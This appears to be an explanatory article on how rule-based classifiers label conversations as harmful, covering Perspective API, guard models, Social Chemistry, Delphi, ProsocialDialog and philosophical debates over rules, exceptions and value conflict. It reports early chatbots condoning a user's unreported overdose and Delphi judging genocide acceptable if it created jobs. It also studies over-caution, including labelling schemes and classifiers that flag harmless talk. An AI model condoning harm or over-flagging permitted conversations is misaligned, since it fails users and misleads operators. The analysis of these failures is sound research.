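# Cultural differences, conflicting values and over-caution in rule-based harm classification of conversations

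## What it means to classify a conversation by rules

A harm classifier is any system that judges whether a message or a whole conversation is harmful. Social networks use them on posts, newspapers on reader comments, and AI companies on both sides of chatbot conversations. The classifier produces a harm label, such as "safe", "needs caution" or "unsafe", or a number that someone later turns into a label. The label is nearly always based on a rule. This may be a general rule about conduct, such as "it is wrong to lie to your family", or a clause in a written policy, the text in which a company or a community defines what counts as harmful.

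In a constructed example, one relative writes, "The doctors say Grandma is dying. We agreed not to tell her." Another replies, "Good. Hide the letter." Under the rule "it is wrong to lie to your family", this exchange counts as harmful because the two are deceiving a family member and the reply encourages it.

Culture matters in this case because people in some places expect relatives to bear bad news on a patient's behalf, while people in others think she has a right to know her diagnosis. The relationship matters too, since "Hide the letter" means something different coming from a granddaughter who nurses her every day than from a grandson who hopes she won't change her will. Honesty and kindness also conflict here, but the rule is only about honesty.

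### What goes in and what comes out

How much of this a classifier can take into account depends on what it receives. In *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) describe what a judgement about social norms would need in principle as a function f(c, C, K, R), where c is the remark under judgement, C is the context (chiefly the earlier turns of the conversation), K is background knowledge about the speakers and the world, and R is a set of social rules. In the grandmother case, c is "Good. Hide the letter.", C includes the message before it, K might include the fact that Grandma once asked never to hear bad news from a doctor, and R includes the rule about lying. Galetzka and colleagues count a remark as acceptable if the other speaker, or any third person who knows the context, can see it as non-offensive. They don't specify which third person,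 and the verdict may well depend on who it is.

Perspective API, a free service for scoring comments that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, uses little besides c. It takes a sentence or a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", an umbrella term for rude or harmful language. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the same text therefore gets the same score whoever wrote it and whoever was meant to read it, and that the service scores only the first 501 characters. Without the surrounding conversation, "Good. Hide the letter." reads as a remark about the mail.

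Newer systems can consider more context. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model, which is a language model trained or instructed to classify harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it can classify single messages or full chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that builds over time. But a classifier still can't take into account what Grandma said years ago about doctors and bad news unless somebody types it into the chat.

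The outputs vary too. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, had to translate the answers of several moderation systems into a common form before they could compare them:

- Llama Guard 3, from Meta, returns a safe-or-unsafe flag and a hazard category, one of 14.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, returns the probability that a text violates a given policy.
- WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives three yes-or-no answers: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the chatbot's response is harmful, and whether that response is a refusal. It names no category of harm.

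The people who run a service decide what follows from a label, and the consequences vary widely. Discourse, which makes forum software, offers a plugin that uses Perspective scores to ask users whether they are sure about a post before they submit it, or to flag the post for moderators. A common consequence in a chatbot is a refusal or a blocked answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing, the removal of forum posts and the loss of an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent. Users can appeal.

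OpenAI notifies the police when its staff find an imminent and credible risk to others. It did so more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI didn't say how many conversations led to those referrals, so outsiders can't work out how often the flags were wrong. The harm from a mistaken label depends heavily on the action that follows it. A forum user has to make one extra click, but someone else could lose an account or get a visit from the police.

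### Four ways of using a rule

The oldest method is the word list. The operator writes down forbidden words, and software catches every message that contains one. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) liken these early filters to a "find and replace" tool and note that people got around them with small alterations. Unlike later methods, word lists allow anyone who has the list to predict the result exactly. OpenAI still names blocklists among its tools. A list is useless for the grandmother messages because, although it might catch "dying", no word in the exchange marks it as a lie.

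Classifiers trained on labelled examples came next. A company writes guidelines, and people called raters use them to label thousands of messages. Training then adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the raters' labels. The rule is now implicit because, as OpenAI explains, the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from what messages with the same label have in common. If the company changes a rule, it needs new labels and another round of training, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling the old data is often impractical. Raters also disagree with one another, and their disagreements become part of the training data.

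An implicit rule can come to differ from the published one without anybody noticing. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues found that, under the instructions for raters, either condition was enough. Raters could therefore label a rude remark toxic even if it would drive nobody away, and the model learned from such labels.

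A third design makes the rule visible again by returning a rule of thumb with the label. A rule of thumb is a short general judgement of an action, such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am". The best-known resource for training such systems is ProsocialDialog, a 2022 collection of conversations with crowd-written rules of thumb. For the grandmother messages, the output might be "needs caution" with the rule "it is wrong to lie to your family". The relatives would then know which rule they were disputing, but a reader can't tell from the output whether that rule actually produced the label.

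Some guard models take a written policy as input. The operator supplies the policy with the conversation, and the model returns a decision. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a guide for developers at the University of California San Diego, gives a very short policy, under which a request is in violation if it asks for credentials or secret keys. Most policies are longer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria that separate violations from permitted content, and a few borderline examples. It recommends a length of 400 to 600 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Other guard models come with rules already written, such as Llama Guard 3, which uses a hazard list from MLCommons, a body that brings together industry, academia and civil society.

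To reduce false positives and confusion, OpenAI's guide tells policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually". This matters for cases like the grandmother's. Most people would probably say that it is *generally* wrong to lie to your family, and "generally" allows for exceptions such as lying to a dying relative. Without that word, the policy needs an explicit exception, which somebody has to think of beforehand. OpenAI does suggest two supplements: a statement of which policy wins when two conflict, and manual review for ambiguous cases, which it calls especially helpful for regional or language differences.

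Writing a rule down also doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it as written. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, stress that a moderation policy given as a prompt ranks below the instructions of the company that built the model. Even a policy meant as a hard rule is therefore only one of several instructions the model receives. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points changed how well models performed. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in a case study of Facebook's hate speech policies, calls it a paradox that the policies have become more and more rule-like while enforcement by AI seems to work like a standard, closer to "drive with reasonable care" than to a speed limit.

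### The move to written policies

According to Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, platforms have used trained classifiers in content moderation since about 2016. The digital-rights group EFF reports that in 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against violent extremist content as "fairly recent". By EFF's account, platforms began to rely much more on automation in 2020, when the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce just as social media use jumped, and they kept doing so after the emergency.

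The shift to written policies has happened since 2023, when Meta introduced the first Llama Guard, which takes a list of harm categories as part of its input. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would use language models for a "second opinion" on some content, as Bernard reports. Palla and colleagues at Spotify described the general method the following month, calling it "policy-as-prompt", and gpt-oss-safeguard followed in October. The method is attractive because an operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without new labels or retraining.

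Perspective's retirement is a fairly clear end to the earlier period. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and February 2026 as the cut-off for new requests. It attributes the decision to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, with the *New York Times* among its users, and they found 241 research papers that use or study it. Chance and Chang see its end as a sign of a broader shift towards language models that interpret a policy as they apply it.

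That shift is far from complete. Neumann and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still describe machine learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, with people mostly reviewing edge cases and appeals. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content to send to its slower guard model. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone. So the older method's implicit rules, and any errors in them, still affect moderation even where the newer method is in use.

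### Errors, thresholds and two kinds of norm

A harm classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless message that it labels harmful, and a missed harm is a harmful message that it labels harmless. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it labels harmful, and the miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it labels harmless.

Where the system returns a score, someone also has to choose a threshold above which a message counts as harmful. Researchers have often used 0.7 with Perspective. A comment that scores 0.6 passes at that threshold but is flagged at 0.5, so a more cautious operator using the same model will catch more harm and raise more false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that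 70% of people would object. They add that, in practice, researchers chose the threshold study by study without documenting the choice. The policy text can also make a system more cautious. When OpenAI deploys a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

Both kinds of error presuppose a right answer, which in practice is usually a set of human labels. These labels are evidence of descriptive norms, which are facts about what a group of people approves of, rather than prescriptive norms, which are claims about what people ought to do. For example, "It is wrong to lie to your family" is a prescriptive norm, but when a hundred raters endorse it, the researcher learns only that these hundred people disapprove of such lies. Similarly, a survey could establish whether most people in Grandma's town approve of hiding a terminal diagnosis,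 but it would not settle whether her relatives ought to hide the letter.

Definitions of harm tend to combine evaluations with predictions. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combines an evaluation ("rude", "unreasonable") with a prediction that people will leave the discussion. That prediction is doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on the platform. A written policy, by contrast, records what an operator has decided to allow. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum whose operators want to find posts about cheating in the game, which they may do without judging whether talk of cheating is immoral.

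The grandmother's relatives could therefore object to their label for two reasons. They might think the classifier had failed to predict what its raters would say about the letter, or they might accept the prediction but deny that those raters have any standing to judge their family. More labels from the same raters would help with the bad prediction but would not address the objection to the raters' standing.

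## How crowd-written rules of thumb become harm labels

Rules of thumb like the one used to condemn the grandmother's relatives came from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers carried the workers' rules from one dataset to the next until a classifier could use them to label conversations. Each dataset kept only part of what the workers had recorded.

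### Writing the rules

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) started with 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 32,000 were post titles from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 were post titles from another where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Another 30,000 were sentences from very short stories, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. One post title was "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend". The full post may have explained how sick she was or what the writer had promised her, but the crowd workers saw only the title.

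For each situation, a worker wrote between one and five rules of thumb, which sometimes clashed. Every rule had to state an action and a judgement of it, make sense without the situation, and apply to more than one case. "It is rude not to share your mac'n'cheese with your younger brother" was too specific. The instructions told workers to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old. This is a sensible way to bring out rules that adults rarely say aloud, but explanations for five-year-olds tend to leave out exceptions. Workers wrote 292,000 rules, with an average length of ten words.

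Forbes and colleagues also had workers break each rule down into 12 attributes. These include whether the action is legal, how much cultural pressure the worker feels for or against it, and whether the rule concerns morality, social convention or advice. Workers also estimated how many people would agree with the rule, on a scale from "almost no one" to "universally true". The example for the midpoint, where about half of people agree, was "It's okay to have an abortion". These estimates are guesses that vary between workers. When 50 workers annotated each of 400 rules, women, city dwellers and more educated workers tended to expect slightly more agreement.

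Forbes and colleagues called their rules descriptive and limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America. They warned that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, for example, may be acceptable in one culture but not in another. Of their 137 workers, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Readers of the original dataset can therefore tell roughly whose opinion a rule expresses and how widely the workers thought it was shared.

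They then trained language models to write rules for new situations. Human judges rated the relevance of rules from T5, a Google model, at an average of 2.78 on a scale from 1 to 3. The model did much worse at matching a rule to the right level of agreement, meaning how many people hold it, with a score of 0.42 out of 1.

### From one worker's rule to the view of society

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model that returns a moral judgement of almost any short description. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million judgements compiled from five existing datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Social Chemistry supplied about 1.45 million of the judgements.

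The researchers got so many judgements from 292,000 rules by rewording them, which helps a model cope with varied language but adds no new opinions. They turned actions into questions, attached situations to them and reversed the rules. For instance, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and trained Delphi to agree with the original and disagree with the reversal.

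The conversion also removed information. Social Chemistry's five grades of judgement, from "very bad" to "very good", became three: positive, negative and discretionary (up to the individual). Jiang and colleagues don't list the estimates of agreement among the fields used for training. Yet Delphi's yes-or-no answer to a moral statement is supposed to show whether "general society" agrees, so a rule that one worker wrote for one Reddit title is treated as evidence of what society thinks.

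Delphi's output matched the workers' judgement on 92.8% of examples held back from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's general-purpose language model. Delphi was therefore good at predicting what these workers, or people like them, would say.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applies rules of thumb to chatbots' replies. It contains 38,000 pairs of a prompt and a reply, with 99,000 distinct rules that explain why a reply may seem acceptable or problematic. The researchers said they wanted to make the moral assumptions in chatbots' replies easier to study, not to settle moral ambiguities.

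### Staging the conversations

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) had the more practical aim of getting chatbots to object politely and give a reason, with rules of thumb as the reasons. Chatbots of the time tended to go along with whatever a user wrote. Kim and colleagues gave three of them the message "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone", and all three condoned it. Other systems changed the subject, which could also shut down harmless talk about race or gender.

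To find examples of wrongdoing, they first took the 36,000 situations from Social Chemistry in which a rule was aimed at the writer and workers had reported either pressure against the action or strong pressure in favour of it. They then added 9,700 scenarios that the ETHICS dataset marks as clearly wrong, and 12,000 social media posts with demeaning implications about particular groups.

GPT-3 then drafted the opening of each conversation: a problematic statement, a question about it and an answer. Kim and colleagues used a model for this because writing such material can distress people. One of their prompts described the speaker as "a toxically biased chatbot". Crowdworkers chose or wrote rules of thumb that applied to the conversation and used them to write a reply steering the speaker towards better behaviour. GPT-3 continued as the speaker, the workers replied again, and other workers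 checked the results for incoherence and harshness. The dataset has 58,137 dialogues, 331,362 utterances and about 160,000 different rules.

This method produces plenty of bad behaviour without anyone having to invent it, but it probably produces few speakers with a good reason for breaking a rule. The selection favoured actions that workers disapproved of, and the prompts then had GPT-3 play someone objectionable. Kim and colleagues added ordinary conversations from other datasets when they trained their classifier, but small talk doesn't teach a model what a justified lie looks like.

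### Three raters and five labels

Three raters then judged each of the problematic speaker's utterances in context, which gave 497,043 safety annotations. They had three categories to choose from:

- "Casual" covers ordinary talk, polite disagreement and admissions of fault.
- "Needs caution" covers anything rude, unethical, biased, offensive or dangerous that falls short of an emergency, including breaches of social norms.
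- "Needs intervention" covers cases where a person should step in, such as imminent danger, threats of violence, self-harm, and medical or health issues.

"Needs caution" is a very broad category. It includes running a blender at 5am, because that breaks a social norm, as well as racist abuse. Social Chemistry had separated manners from morality and "bad" from "very bad", but the new label makes neither distinction.

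Kim and colleagues combined the three votes into five final labels:

| Votes from the three raters | Final label |
|---|---|
| Three for "casual" | Casual |
| One for "needs caution", two for "casual" | Possibly needs caution |
| Two for "needs caution", one for "casual" | Probably needs caution |
| Three for "needs caution" | Needs caution |
| At least one for "needs intervention" | Needs intervention |

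This scheme preserves more disagreement than using the most common answer as the label would. It is also lopsided, because one worried rater is enough to trigger some kind of warning, while "casual" requires all three to agree. Kim and colleagues defend the rule for "needs intervention" by arguing that emergencies must not be missed.

The effect on harmless messages can be large. If each of the three raters independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless remark, the chance that all three call it casual is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The remark therefore gets some other label about 27% of the time.

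Raters did disagree often. Kim and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49. This statistic compares the disagreement that researchers observe, D_o, with the disagreement they would expect if raters had handed out the same labels at random, D_e:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A value of 0.49 means the raters disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. Kim and colleagues call this good agreement, and it may be for such a subjective task, but many labels must still have depended on which three people did the rating.

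They also report that 42% of utterances carry the label "needs caution". That figure doesn't show how common such talk is in real life, because they chose the situations and prompted GPT-3 to produce it.

### Canary: a label with a rule attached

Kim and colleagues used the dataset to train Canary, a version of T5 that reads a conversation and writes out a label followed by one or more rules. They describe what it learns as p(s, r | c), the probability of a safety label s and rules r given the conversation c. Here c stands for the dialogue so far and not just the latest remark. The rules of probability allow the expression to be split in two:

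p(s, r | c) = p(s | c) × p(r | s, c)

The split matches the order of Canary's output. In the training examples, the label comes before the rule, as in "needs caution" and then "It is wrong to call 911 just for fun." In ordinary word-by-word generation, the label is therefore fixed before Canary generates any of the rule. The rule may explain the label well, but the model didn't derive the label from it. Canary gives no rule for conversations it labels "casual."

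The best version of Canary, which Kim and colleagues first trained on Delphi's Norm Bank, matched the label produced by three raters' votes on 77.1% of the test set. The same T5 model without extra training on norms reached 73.4%. Extra training on the Moral Integrity Corpus raised this to 74.0%, while training on Social Chemistry alone lowered it slightly to 73.1%. Training on rules of thumb thus improved accuracy little until the researchers used the much larger Norm Bank. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed harms together as errors, so a forum operator couldn't tell from the 77.1% how many harmless messages Canary would flag.

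The rules were more clearly useful for writing replies. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3 reply to 600 test dialogues that Canary had labelled as something other than casual, both with and without Canary's rules in the prompt. Human judges preferred the replies with rules two to three times as often as those without, both overall and for encouraging good behaviour. They also preferred replies that used Canary's rules 55.7% of the time, against 28.4% for replies that used irrelevant or random rules, which suggests that the content of the rules mattered.

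### The grandmother's letter, step by step

Suppose someone had published a Reddit post titled "not telling my grandmother that she is dying" before the data for Social Chemistry was collected. A worker might have written the rule "It is wrong to lie to your family" and guessed that most people would agree. The dataset would have included that guess but not the text of the post, where the writer might have explained that the grandmother had asked not to know.

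The situation would then probably have passed ProsocialDialog's filter, because the rule is aimed at the writer and many people feel pressure not to lie. GPT-3 would have turned it into "I'm not going to tell my grandmother that she is dying" and added a motive, perhaps, given its role, that she would only make a fuss. A crowdworker would have picked the rule about lying and replied that Grandma deserves the truth.

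If two of the three raters had found the conversation casual and one had voted for caution, the final label would have been "possibly needs caution". But the examples of "needs intervention" include medical issues, and a single rater who put a terminal diagnosis in that category would have determined the final label regardless of the other two votes.

Years later, the relatives in the constructed example write "Good. Hide the letter." Canary, trained on dialogues like this one, might return "needs caution" and "It is wrong to lie to your family". Someone reading this output couldn't tell that the rule began as one worker's response to a title, or that the training dialogue featured a callous grandchild.

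In one ProsocialDialog exchange, a speaker wants to cut ties with a grandmother and an aunt. The label is "possibly needs caution", and the rule is that families should try to work out their problems. The speaker then explains that these relatives cut off contact first, after the speaker had an abortion. Many readers would sympathise more with the speaker after learning this, but the label rises to "probably needs caution", meaning that two raters voted for caution instead of one. The crowdworker's reply advises that family should be there for one another "no matter what". One dialogue can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a rule about family loyalty can count against the person whom the family rejected.

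### Limits and safeguards

Kim and colleagues hired 212 workers to write the rules, all residents of the United States or Canada. Among those who answered a survey, 73% were white, 62% leaned liberal and 62% had no religion. Kim and colleagues state that the rules mainly reflect US culture, cover only part of it, and could lead to socially unacceptable outputs in other places or at later times. They also report that Canary sometimes produces irrelevant rules and sometimes marks casual talk as needing caution or even intervention.

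They took some precautions. They released every rater's individual annotations so other researchers could, for instance, require two votes before labeling an utterance as needing caution. They kept Canary separate from their chatbot so an operator could update Canary when norms change without retraining the whole system. They also included posts that demean minorities, paired with rules that reject the demeaning claim, to counter prejudice among the majority.

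Another safeguard is the label name "needs caution", which describes how a chatbot should respond, whereas "unsafe" describes the content. Kim and colleagues chose this approach so that a conversation about, say, being gay would not get a stigmatising label merely because the subject is sensitive. This is better than blocking the subject. However, the instructions still asked raters whether the speaker's behaviour and situation were potentially unethical, problematic or dangerous, so a rater who disapproved of the speaker would vote for caution whatever the label was called. The intention is reasonable, but Kim and colleagues leave the effect of their design on marginalised groups to future research.

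### Is a predicted opinion a moral judgement?

Delphi, ProsocialDialog's best source of norms, was already controversial when ProsocialDialog appeared. Visitors to Delphi's website had quickly found absurd and offensive outputs, and the site gained a disclaimer within days. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, report that it called practising drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30, and genocide "okay" if it created jobs.

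Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the project would be misconceived even if better training could fix such mistakes. They compared it with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Moral questions have no answer that can be measured in this way, so the average answer may simply be the majority's prejudice. Their example is hostility to Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe share.

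They also rejected the claim that Delphi only describes. A survey can report that people disagree, but a system's answer that "it's wrong" is an instruction not to do it. They argued that societies form their ethics through argument, and that people must be able to contest a judgement and hold someone responsible for it. With Delphi, nobody is clearly responsible, because the crowdworkers don't control the new judgements, the model can't be held accountable for them, and its developers can attribute them to the crowdworkers. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism to any such system in a later version of the paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They wrote that such a system at best mimics a specific population at a specific time.

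High agreement with human raters doesn't answer this objection, because a model can get a ranking right without showing which principle, if any, lies behind it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of which moral theory Delphi's outputs resemble, gives the example of running over one person to save four. Nearly everyone considers this better than running over four to save one. But a utilitarian, who judges actions by their overall results, would permit it, while a deontologist, who believes in duties such as not killing, would call both wrong.

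Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that Delphi's norms are descriptive, not prescriptive. They liken it to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They add that treating the majority's opinion as binding requires further arguments, which they don't offer. They also argue that contradictory training data are not a fatal flaw, because moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in that way.

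The reply about contradictory data seems right, as far as it goes, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. The World Values Survey breaks its results down by country or region, so a reader knows whose opinion each figure represents. Delphi outputs "it's rude" without giving a population, percentage or date. Jiang and colleagues may intend this as a prediction about American crowdworkers, but a user has to read their paper to learn that.

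The distinction becomes even harder to maintain once a chatbot uses the prediction to control a conversation. Forbes and colleagues set out to describe what some North Americans approve of. Two years later, Kim and colleagues argued that chatbots should infer the appropriate social rules and guide users to follow them. This use is prescriptive, so it needs the further arguments that Jiang and colleagues declined to give. Kim and colleagues built the system even though they cite Talat's criticism and accept that a crowd's opinion isn't the same as moral correctness.

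This gap hardly matters for many of their rules. People of almost any moral outlook can find a reason not to pull a fire alarm as a prank, and a chatbot that politely objects is better than one that encourages it. The gap does matter for rules such as "it is wrong to lie to your family", because decent people disagree about them and the person receiving the label may belong to a group that nobody consulted.

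### Rule-generating classifiers since 2025

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) have since narrowed the claims made for Delphi. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they present it as a system that predicts the moral judgements of US participants, and they describe the Norm Bank as the work of "primarily" educated, white crowdworkers. They thereby concede much of what Talat and colleagues had said about whose morality Delphi reflects. They still defend learning from many people's examples, partly because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

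They also tested a hybrid that combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill". The system breaks a description into parts, judges each part using both Delphi and the principles, and marks which judgements contradict one another. A solver then looks for the combination of judgements that best satisfies the logical constraints. In "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", for example, Delphi's positive judgement of the greater good conflicts with several negative judgements, and the hybrid reaches a negative verdict. A reader can inspect these steps, which isn't possible with Canary's label. But somebody has to choose the ten principles, so the hybrid still reflects its designers' values.

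Commercial moderation mostly does not use a model to generate a rule of thumb for each conversation. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard return verdicts without one. Systems such as gpt-oss-safeguard take a written policy as input, so the operator decides on the rule beforehand.

This change answers part of Talat and colleagues' objection about responsibility. If a forum's written policy forbids deceiving a patient, the forum's operators chose that rule and can be asked to defend or change it. But they may have been thinking only of their own families when they wrote it.

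## Exceptions and conflicts between values

Suppose a family-support forum's written policy includes the rule "it is wrong to lie to your family." Most people would agree with it, but it can still lead to a wrong harm label, either because a case is an exception or because another rule that people also accept supports the opposite label.

### Rules that cover too much and too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even good rules have exceptions. A rule has a purpose, but it picks out cases by an easily recognised feature that usually goes with that purpose. In one of his examples, a restaurant bans dogs because one annoyed the customers. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it does nothing about a shouting child.

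One plausible purpose of the rule against lying to family is to let people make their own decisions with true information. If a grandmother decided years ago that she never wanted to hear bad news from a doctor, her family respects that decision by hiding the doctor's letter, but the rule forbids it. A grandson who wants her house could truthfully tell her that her blood pressure is excellent and let her draw the wrong conclusion about her health. The rule doesn't cover this because he hasn't lied. In a harm classifier, the first kind of error (over-inclusion) produces false alarms, and the second (under-inclusion) produces missed harms.

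How much damage this does depends on how firmly people hold to the rule. In ordinary English, a rule of thumb is a guide that people drop when it clearly gives a bad result, as when the restaurant owner lets the guide dog in. Schauer contrasts this with a binding, or "entrenched", rule, which people follow even when it fails its purpose. The crowdworkers who wrote rules of thumb for Social Chemistry probably meant them in the ordinary way. But a forum applies those rules as binding if its software hides every post that a classifier labels as a breach and no moderator can overturn the label.

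Writing exceptions into the policy helps only with the cases somebody foresees. "It is wrong to lie to your family unless they have asked not to know" is still a generalisation, and it would excuse the grandson even if Grandma had asked not to know about a broken wrist when she was thirty. The operators also cannot keep a rule binding while letting moderators drop it whenever it fails its purpose. Moderators would then be applying the purpose directly, and the rule would only be advice about what usually serves it.

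### Could a classifier do without rules?

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. His main argument is that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to that person, but Dancy argues that this reason disappears if the borrower discovers that the lender stole it from a library. Lying may work the same way, since players in a bluffing game expect it and would be disappointed without it. On this view, no list of rules and exceptions could be complete, however carefully the exceptions were drawn.

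Brad Hooker replied in *Moral Particularism: Wrong and Bad* (2000) that people would find it hard to trust a particularist. Shared rules let people predict what others will do, but someone who makes a deal with a particularist can't be confident that the particularist will still see the promise as a reason when the time comes to keep it.

Similar arguments apply to moderation. A forum user who can read the rule knows before posting what the operators will remove. A binding rule also limits discretion, so a moderator who dislikes a particular family, or a particular kind of family, has less room to act on that dislike. Schauer himself was wary of the common argument that rules treat everyone equally, because a rule also gives the same treatment to cases that differ in important ways, such as the loving granddaughter and the greedy grandson.

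OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for explicit rules. The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI argues that a written rule lets outsiders tell whether a surprising behaviour is "a bug or a feature" and gives them something definite to criticise. It also points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation, so a specific rule can make its behaviour more predictable than case-by-case guesswork. Finally, it argues that intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make, so even a very clever model couldn't work everything out from "be helpful and safe".

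These are good reasons to have rules, and the point about missing information is especially strong for a classifier that receives only two short messages. Dancy's approach requires someone who knows the case well. But operators who make a rule binding accept in advance that some verdicts will be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many are wrong and what happens to the people who receive them.

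### How often does context reverse a judgement?

To study how extra facts change moral judgements, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, built a system that reads a short description, such as "offering someone a cup of coffee", and generates a question about it. "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question because giving coffee to a colleague is courteous, but giving it to a toddler is irresponsible. "When did you offer it?" is much less useful because few answers would change the judgement.

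To get examples of good questions, the researchers showed each of 6,425 situations to five crowdworkers and had them write what they would ask a colleague who wanted advice. Two or more workers wrote exactly the same question for only 10% of the situations. This suggests that a policy writer would struggle to list in advance every fact that might matter.

They then trained the system by trial and error. For each question q about a situation s, another model invented an answer that should weaken the usual judgement, a_w, and one that should strengthen it, a_s. Delphi, the model that predicts moral judgements, assessed the situation with each answer added, and the question earned this reward:

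r(s, q, a_w, a_s) = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s)

P_w and P_s are the probabilities that Delphi gives to "bad", "ok" and "good" after the weakening and the strengthening answer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they differ more. A question therefore scores higher when its possible answers would lead Delphi to different verdicts. For the grandmother's letter, "Did she ask not to be told?" should score well.

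In the final test, 25% of the invented answers flipped Delphi's judgement. A simpler method, which generated many questions and picked the one with the largest divergence, reached 33%. Human raters also judged 500 test situations. They could think of an answer that would weaken their judgement for 47% of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 41% for a plain "why" question.

The raters' answers show that many short descriptions leave out a fact that could decide the case. A chatbot can ask about it, but a classifier that scores forum posts in bulk usually can't. The figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary moral judgements are wrong. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the system to look for reversals, and they measured whether people could imagine a fact that would change the verdict, not how often such a fact is true. Most of the workers were also in the United States.

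### When two sound rules conflict

Learning more facts doesn't resolve every conflict between values. The relatives might know everything about Grandma's wishes, her illness and one another's motives, and still have to choose between telling her the truth and sparing her distress.

W. D. Ross gave the classic account of such choices in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, showing gratitude, helping others and not harming them. He counted truthfulness as a kind of promise-keeping because he thought people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie. He called these duties prima facie, meaning that each always counts for or against an action but may be outweighed. What a person ought to do depends on all the duties that apply, and Ross offered no formula or fixed ranking for weighing them.

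A duty still counts when another duty outweighs it. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help at a car accident did the right thing, but still owes the friend an explanation. For Ross, the lie to Grandma likewise counts against the relatives' plan, even if the plan is right overall. Dancy thinks the lie might not count against it at all.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin argued that some genuine values can't all be achieved together and that no common scale can measure them, so a person may lose something important whatever they choose. This view, called value pluralism, differs from moral relativism because Berlin didn't think every choice or moral outlook is as good as any other. If he is right, some conversations have no single correct harm label, and two careful raters could disagree about the letter without either being mistaken.

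Social Chemistry contains a neat example. For the situation "punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list four rules of thumb:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
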